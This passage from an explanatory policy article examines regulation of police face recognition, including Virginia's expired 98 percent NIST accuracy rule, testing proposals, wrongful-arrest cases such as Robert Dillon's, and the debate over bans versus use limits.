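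Of the 151 departments that had not used face recognition, 132 had never considered it. Of these, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 gave no particular reason, and only eight cited difficulty with the state's model policy or its reporting guide. The other 19 had considered the technology and decided against it. Thirteen of them cited money, and one cited the model policy.

The survey gives little support to the idea that regulation kept police from using face recognition. It is weaker evidence about the 98 percent rule itself, because the reasons departments could choose from did not include the rule or the list of approved products. A department that rejected a product because it was unapproved would have had to write that in.

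The State Police also reported no searches for 2022 to 2024, and they stopped using the DataWorks Plus system in March 2024. Their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* again records no searches, and it lists no replacement system. There is therefore no evidence from Virginia on whether an algorithm that meets the 98 percent threshold leads to fewer wrongful arrests than one that fails.

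### The law lapses

All of SB 741, including the 98 percent rule and the reporting duty, expired on 1 July 2026 under the act's last clause. The legislature does not appear to have renewed it. The Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists the act among the laws expiring in 2026 and shows no replacement among that year's new laws.

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* restores a 2021 restriction that bars campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. Any such statute must give the department exclusive control of the system and allow access to its data only with a warrant. The 2021 act imposed the same basic restriction on local police, so the restriction should again apply to them.

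The 2021 act, however, never covered the State Police. SB 741 created their section of the code, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, so there is no earlier version to return to. Its expiry removed their accuracy requirement, their reporting duty and the limit on using matches to obtain warrants. This changes little in practice for an agency with no system, but the section no longer stops it from buying one with a poor NIST score.

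In the 2025 survey, 26 departments said they might consider face recognition within the next two years. One police department explained its reluctance by saying, "I will not expend tax dollars on unknown moves by the legislature." The 26 departments would now need a new statute before adopting the technology.

### Similar rules elsewhere

California's AB 642, which failed, would have required 98 percent accuracy on two datasets and banned uses of the software that lower the score. The ban addressed a weakness in Virginia's law, under which an algorithm could pass on clear mugshots and police could then use it to search with a blurred picture of a half-hidden face. But the ban would have been hard to apply. Almost any crime-scene photo is worse than a mugshot, so a literal reading might have ruled out much of what detectives want the software for. A more lenient reading would have required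 police to know how much each kind of poor photo reduces accuracy, which they could learn only by testing their own system.

In Congress, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025 also includes testing provisions. City rules that require a particular NIST result appear to be rare. Brighton, Colorado, quotes NIST rankings at length in its accountability report under state law, but the city set no minimum score of its own.

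## Whether testing can take the place of a ban

The ACLU helped defeat California's AB 642, which would have required 98 percent accuracy, because it opposes police use of face recognition at any level of accuracy. Vendors prefer rules that favour accurate software and let police use it. Others would allow some police use, but only after tests that resemble police work much more closely than NIST's do.

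### Who holds which position

In *The Critics Were Wrong*, McLaughlin and Castro (2020) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for accuracy rules. They pointed out that the most accurate algorithms in NIST's demographic study showed little or no difference between groups, so they saw no reason to ban the technology. The Security Industry Association holds a similar position. It opposed a federal moratorium bill in 2021, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out*.

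The evidence only partly supports this position, because most algorithms in NIST's 1:1 test still have false match rates that differ between demographic groups. A law could identify the exceptions by setting a numerical limit on that difference, which Virginia never did.

Phil Ting, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Assembly, wrote AB 1215, a 2019 law that barred police from running face recognition on body-camera footage. It expired at the start of 2023, and that year he introduced AB 642, which would instead have allowed police to use face recognition under certain conditions.

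*Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a checklist for state legislators from the Policing Project at New York University School of Law, would ban police use of the technology unless an elected body authorised it, and then only for a limited pilot period. The Policing Project considers testing necessary but thinks NIST's benchmark is insufficient for police work.

The ACLU's state branches object to accuracy rules because such rules legitimize the use of face recognition. When Governor Inslee signed SB 6280, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU's Washington branch called for a moratorium so that historically targeted communities could decide whether anyone should use face surveillance at all (*ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*). The ACLU of Northern California compared any regulation short of a full ban to trying to "block a cannonball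 with cardboard".

### Laboratory photos and police photos

The photos NIST tests with are mostly much better than the ones police search with, so its error rates understate the errors in police searches. *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, the Policing Project's brief for legislators, reports that the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors with webcam-quality photos as with high-quality ones. Police have also searched with grainy surveillance stills and even artists' sketches.

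In *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, a protocol for testing software in new settings, Ho, Black, Agrawala and Li (2020) of Stanford University gave two reasons why laboratory accuracy may not carry over to actual use. An agency's photos may differ from those that developers and testers used, and two agencies may use the same software differently, for example by giving their reviewers different instructions. They recommended that vendors open their systems to outside testers and that users test the software on their own images.

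Industry supporters often argue that a NIST test is enough if an officer reviews the results. The Policing Project calls this "appealing but wrong". Officers may trust the software too much, and people are generally worse at recognising strangers' faces, especially those of another race. Only a test that includes the reviewers can show whether they remove errors or add them.

An operational test of a police department's system is difficult because the testers must know who is actually in each picture. One workable design would use old cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, had established this. Testers would search for each picture twice, once with that person's photo in the gallery and once without it, and the usual reviewers would examine the candidates without knowing which search produced them. The searches with the photo would show how often the department misses the right person,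 and those without it would show how often its staff pick an innocent person. NIST's tests cannot measure the second rate, which matters most to someone at risk of a wrongful arrest.

Such a test needs many cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n searches is (1 − p)^n, which falls to about 5 percent when p is 3/n. A department would need about 300 cases without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that its staff pick an innocent person in less than 1 percent of such searches. It would need another 300 for every group it wanted to compare. A small department like Brighton's is unlikely to have that many.

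The Policing Project recommends a central testing programme, in which one state or federal agency would run scenario tests. These are laboratory trials of a whole system with volunteers and realistic photos. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored such a test in 2020 and found that face masks raised error rates more, on average, for travellers with darker skin. The Policing Project would use NIST's results only as a minimum standard for vendors. It would then require annual operational tests with public results, run either by independent experts or under a protocol written by experts. No agreed protocol existed when the group wrote its brief.

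The gap between laboratory and police photos is therefore a reason for better tests, and it justifies a moratorium only until someone carries them out, which could take a long time. Washington and Colorado have required operational tests for years, but Washington's act does not set a method and Colorado's exempts vendors that take part in NIST's programme.

### What police do with a result

Wrongful arrests usually involve a human mistake as well as a software error. After software falsely matched Robert Williams, Detroit police put his picture in a photo line-up, arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He won a $300,000 settlement from the city in 2024, according to Biometric Update.

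In June 2026 the ACLU sued several Florida officials on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers. A man had tried to lure a young girl from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), an officer photographed surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office probably used those photos for its face recognition search. A sergeant there reported a "93% match" with Dillon. The restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident, then picked Dillon from a line-up.

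The investigator's warrant application omitted several facts that pointed away from Dillon. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county, and Dillon had denied ever visiting the town. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. This is Dillon's account of the case. Biometric Update reported that police said two witnesses had identified him, but his complaint describes only the manager.

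The same sheriff's office sought the arrest of Jalil Richardson for a car theft in Jacksonville. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, 400 miles away, and spent nearly three months in jail in 2026. Action News Jax reported that prosecutors said an 85 percent match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the wrongful arrest of a third man, a 38-year-old whom Payne calls "Nick", after another investigation by Jacksonville officers.

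It is unclear which algorithm picked out Dillon. The sheriff's office uses FACES, which the Pinellas County sheriff runs with Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Pinellas County Sheriff's Office* also lists Idemia as the vendor. But Dillon's lawyers describe FACES as only one of the systems available to the office. They sued the Pinellas sheriff in the original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and dropped him from the July version.

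If the search did run on FACES, the software came from a developer with high NIST rankings, and Virginia had approved two of that developer's algorithms under the 98 percent rule. But no one can look up the software's score without the version number. The same problem arises in the Williams case, where Michigan's police system used components from NEC and Rank One Computing, as The New York Times reported in 2020.

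An accuracy rule would also not fix a weakness in photo line-ups. Face recognition picks people because they resemble the culprit. Police then place the candidate's photo among photos of people who resemble the candidate, so an innocent lookalike is often the closest match to the witness's memory. Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, more than the nine that FAS had documented by March 2026. The lawyers say that in more than half of the 15, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photos.

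A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Let g be the probability that the software's top candidate is guilty, a the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect from the line-up, and b the chance that the witness picks an innocent one. After the witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

In the Virginia example where half the people police search for are missing from the gallery, an algorithm that scores 98 percent gives g = 0.49. Suppose a is 0.9. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who always picks someone would choose an innocent suspect about one time in six. Suppose that chance rises to 0.8 if the suspect is a lookalike.

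| Algorithm | Innocent suspect | Probability of guilt after the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | Ordinary resemblance | 84 percent |
| 98 percent | Lookalike | 52 percent |
| Perfect | Lookalike | 53 percent |

When the suspect is a lookalike, the line-up adds almost nothing to the software's result, and replacing the algorithm with a perfect one raises the probability by only one percentage point. Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face would help far more. In Dillon's case, police could have checked phone location data or the restaurant's payment records.

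A state or city can restrict how police use face recognition results without banning the technology. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face recognition result and a photo line-up, according to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*. Such rules have to specify what further evidence officers need. Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that treated results as investigative leads, but it did not specify this, and an officer could easily take a line-up to be enough.

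### Tracking with an accurate system

A more accurate system makes it easier to track people. The ACLU of Northern California argued that AB 642 would have let police search driver's licence photos and build camera networks that identify everyone who walks past. Sponsors of the federal moratorium bill also object to a mobile face recognition app that immigration and border officers use, and say agencies have used such systems to target immigrants and protesters. A 98 percent accuracy requirement would not prevent these uses and would favour the software best suited to them.

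The main alternative to a ban is to limit how police use face recognition. The Policing Project would forbid them to use it for surveillance with live or stored video, or to search photos scraped from social media. Police could run a search only to investigate a serious felony or to identify someone who was dead, incapacitated or missing. In a criminal investigation, they would first need a warrant based on probable cause that the unknown person in the photo was involved in such a felony. Police could not show probable cause for every face in a crowd of protesters, so the rule would block mass identification however accurate the software became.

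The ACLU worries that under use limits police would still have the software and the databases, and a later legislature could relax the limits. Virginia's prohibition on real-time tracking, for example, expired with the rest of SB 741 in July 2026. But bans can be undone just as easily, and Virginia's legislature replaced its own after about a year. A ban's clearer advantage is that it is easier to enforce, because any search violates it, whereas under use limits an outsider has to find out why police ran each search.

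### Lost uses and evasion

A ban gives up whatever good the technology does, such as identifying a dead body or finding a suspect when police have no other lead. No one has good figures on how often this happens. The New York police ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a campaign page. That figure does not show how many crimes the searches solved, or how many of those crimes detectives would have solved anyway. The pilot period that the Policing Project proposes could provide some evidence if police recorded the outcome of every search.

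Police can also evade a ban by asking another agency to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the city adopted its ban, though none of the searches produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from a neighbouring department at least 13 times.

Testing rules have the same loophole. If a law applies only to the agency that buys or runs the software, a department that receives a name by email may have no duty to test anything. Jacksonville Beach police relied on a search by the sheriff's office, and at least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022. Evasion is therefore a reason to add penalties to either a ban or a testing law. The federal moratorium bill would make unlawfully obtained results inadmissible in court and let the people affected sue. Washington's legislators removed the right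 to sue from SB 6280 before passing it.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Better records and tests could settle some of the dispute by showing how much accuracy falls with police photos, whether reviewers catch false matches, and how many cases depend on a search. They could also improve the count of wrongful arrests. The 15 known cases are a minimum, since defendants may never learn that police used face recognition or see the other possible matches. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville officers arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, maintained that FACES had produced a false match but could not get enough information before trial to challenge the match, according to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*.

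Testing cannot settle whether the government should be able to identify anyone in a public place. The ACLU of Northern California objects both to errors on Black and Brown faces and to surveillance itself, so it would still want a ban if vendors eliminated the errors. Dillon is white, and Biometric Update suggests that more cases like his could weaken the claim that face recognition is biased but would not make a match a better basis for arrest.

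The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Vendors would let police use the best available software, and the Policing Project would forbid police from using any until an elected body had approved a trial. The choice depends on whether a missed suspect or a wrongful arrest seems worse, and on who is likely to be harmed by each.

### Where bans stand

In 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition. Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda followed the same year, and Santa Cruz in 2020. The ACLU of Northern California counted twenty US cities with bans during the debate over AB 642. In July 2026 Dillon's lawyers counted at least twenty jurisdictions, including Boston, Minneapolis, King County and the state of Vermont. The two groups may have used different definitions, but their counts suggest that bans have spread slowly since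 2023.

Virginia's restriction on local and campus police returned in July 2026 because a law expired, without a new vote for a ban. In New York, Ban the Scan lists four state bills and two city bills that would ban various uses of face recognition. In New Jersey, the sponsors of bills still want to learn how police use the technology before they choose restrictions, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026).

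In September 2026, Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which they first introduced in 2020. It would bar federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance until Congress passed a new law to allow it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). State and local governments would also have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain grants, including police grants. Washington and Colorado could keep their testing laws, but they would risk losing that money unless they also suspended use of the technology. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
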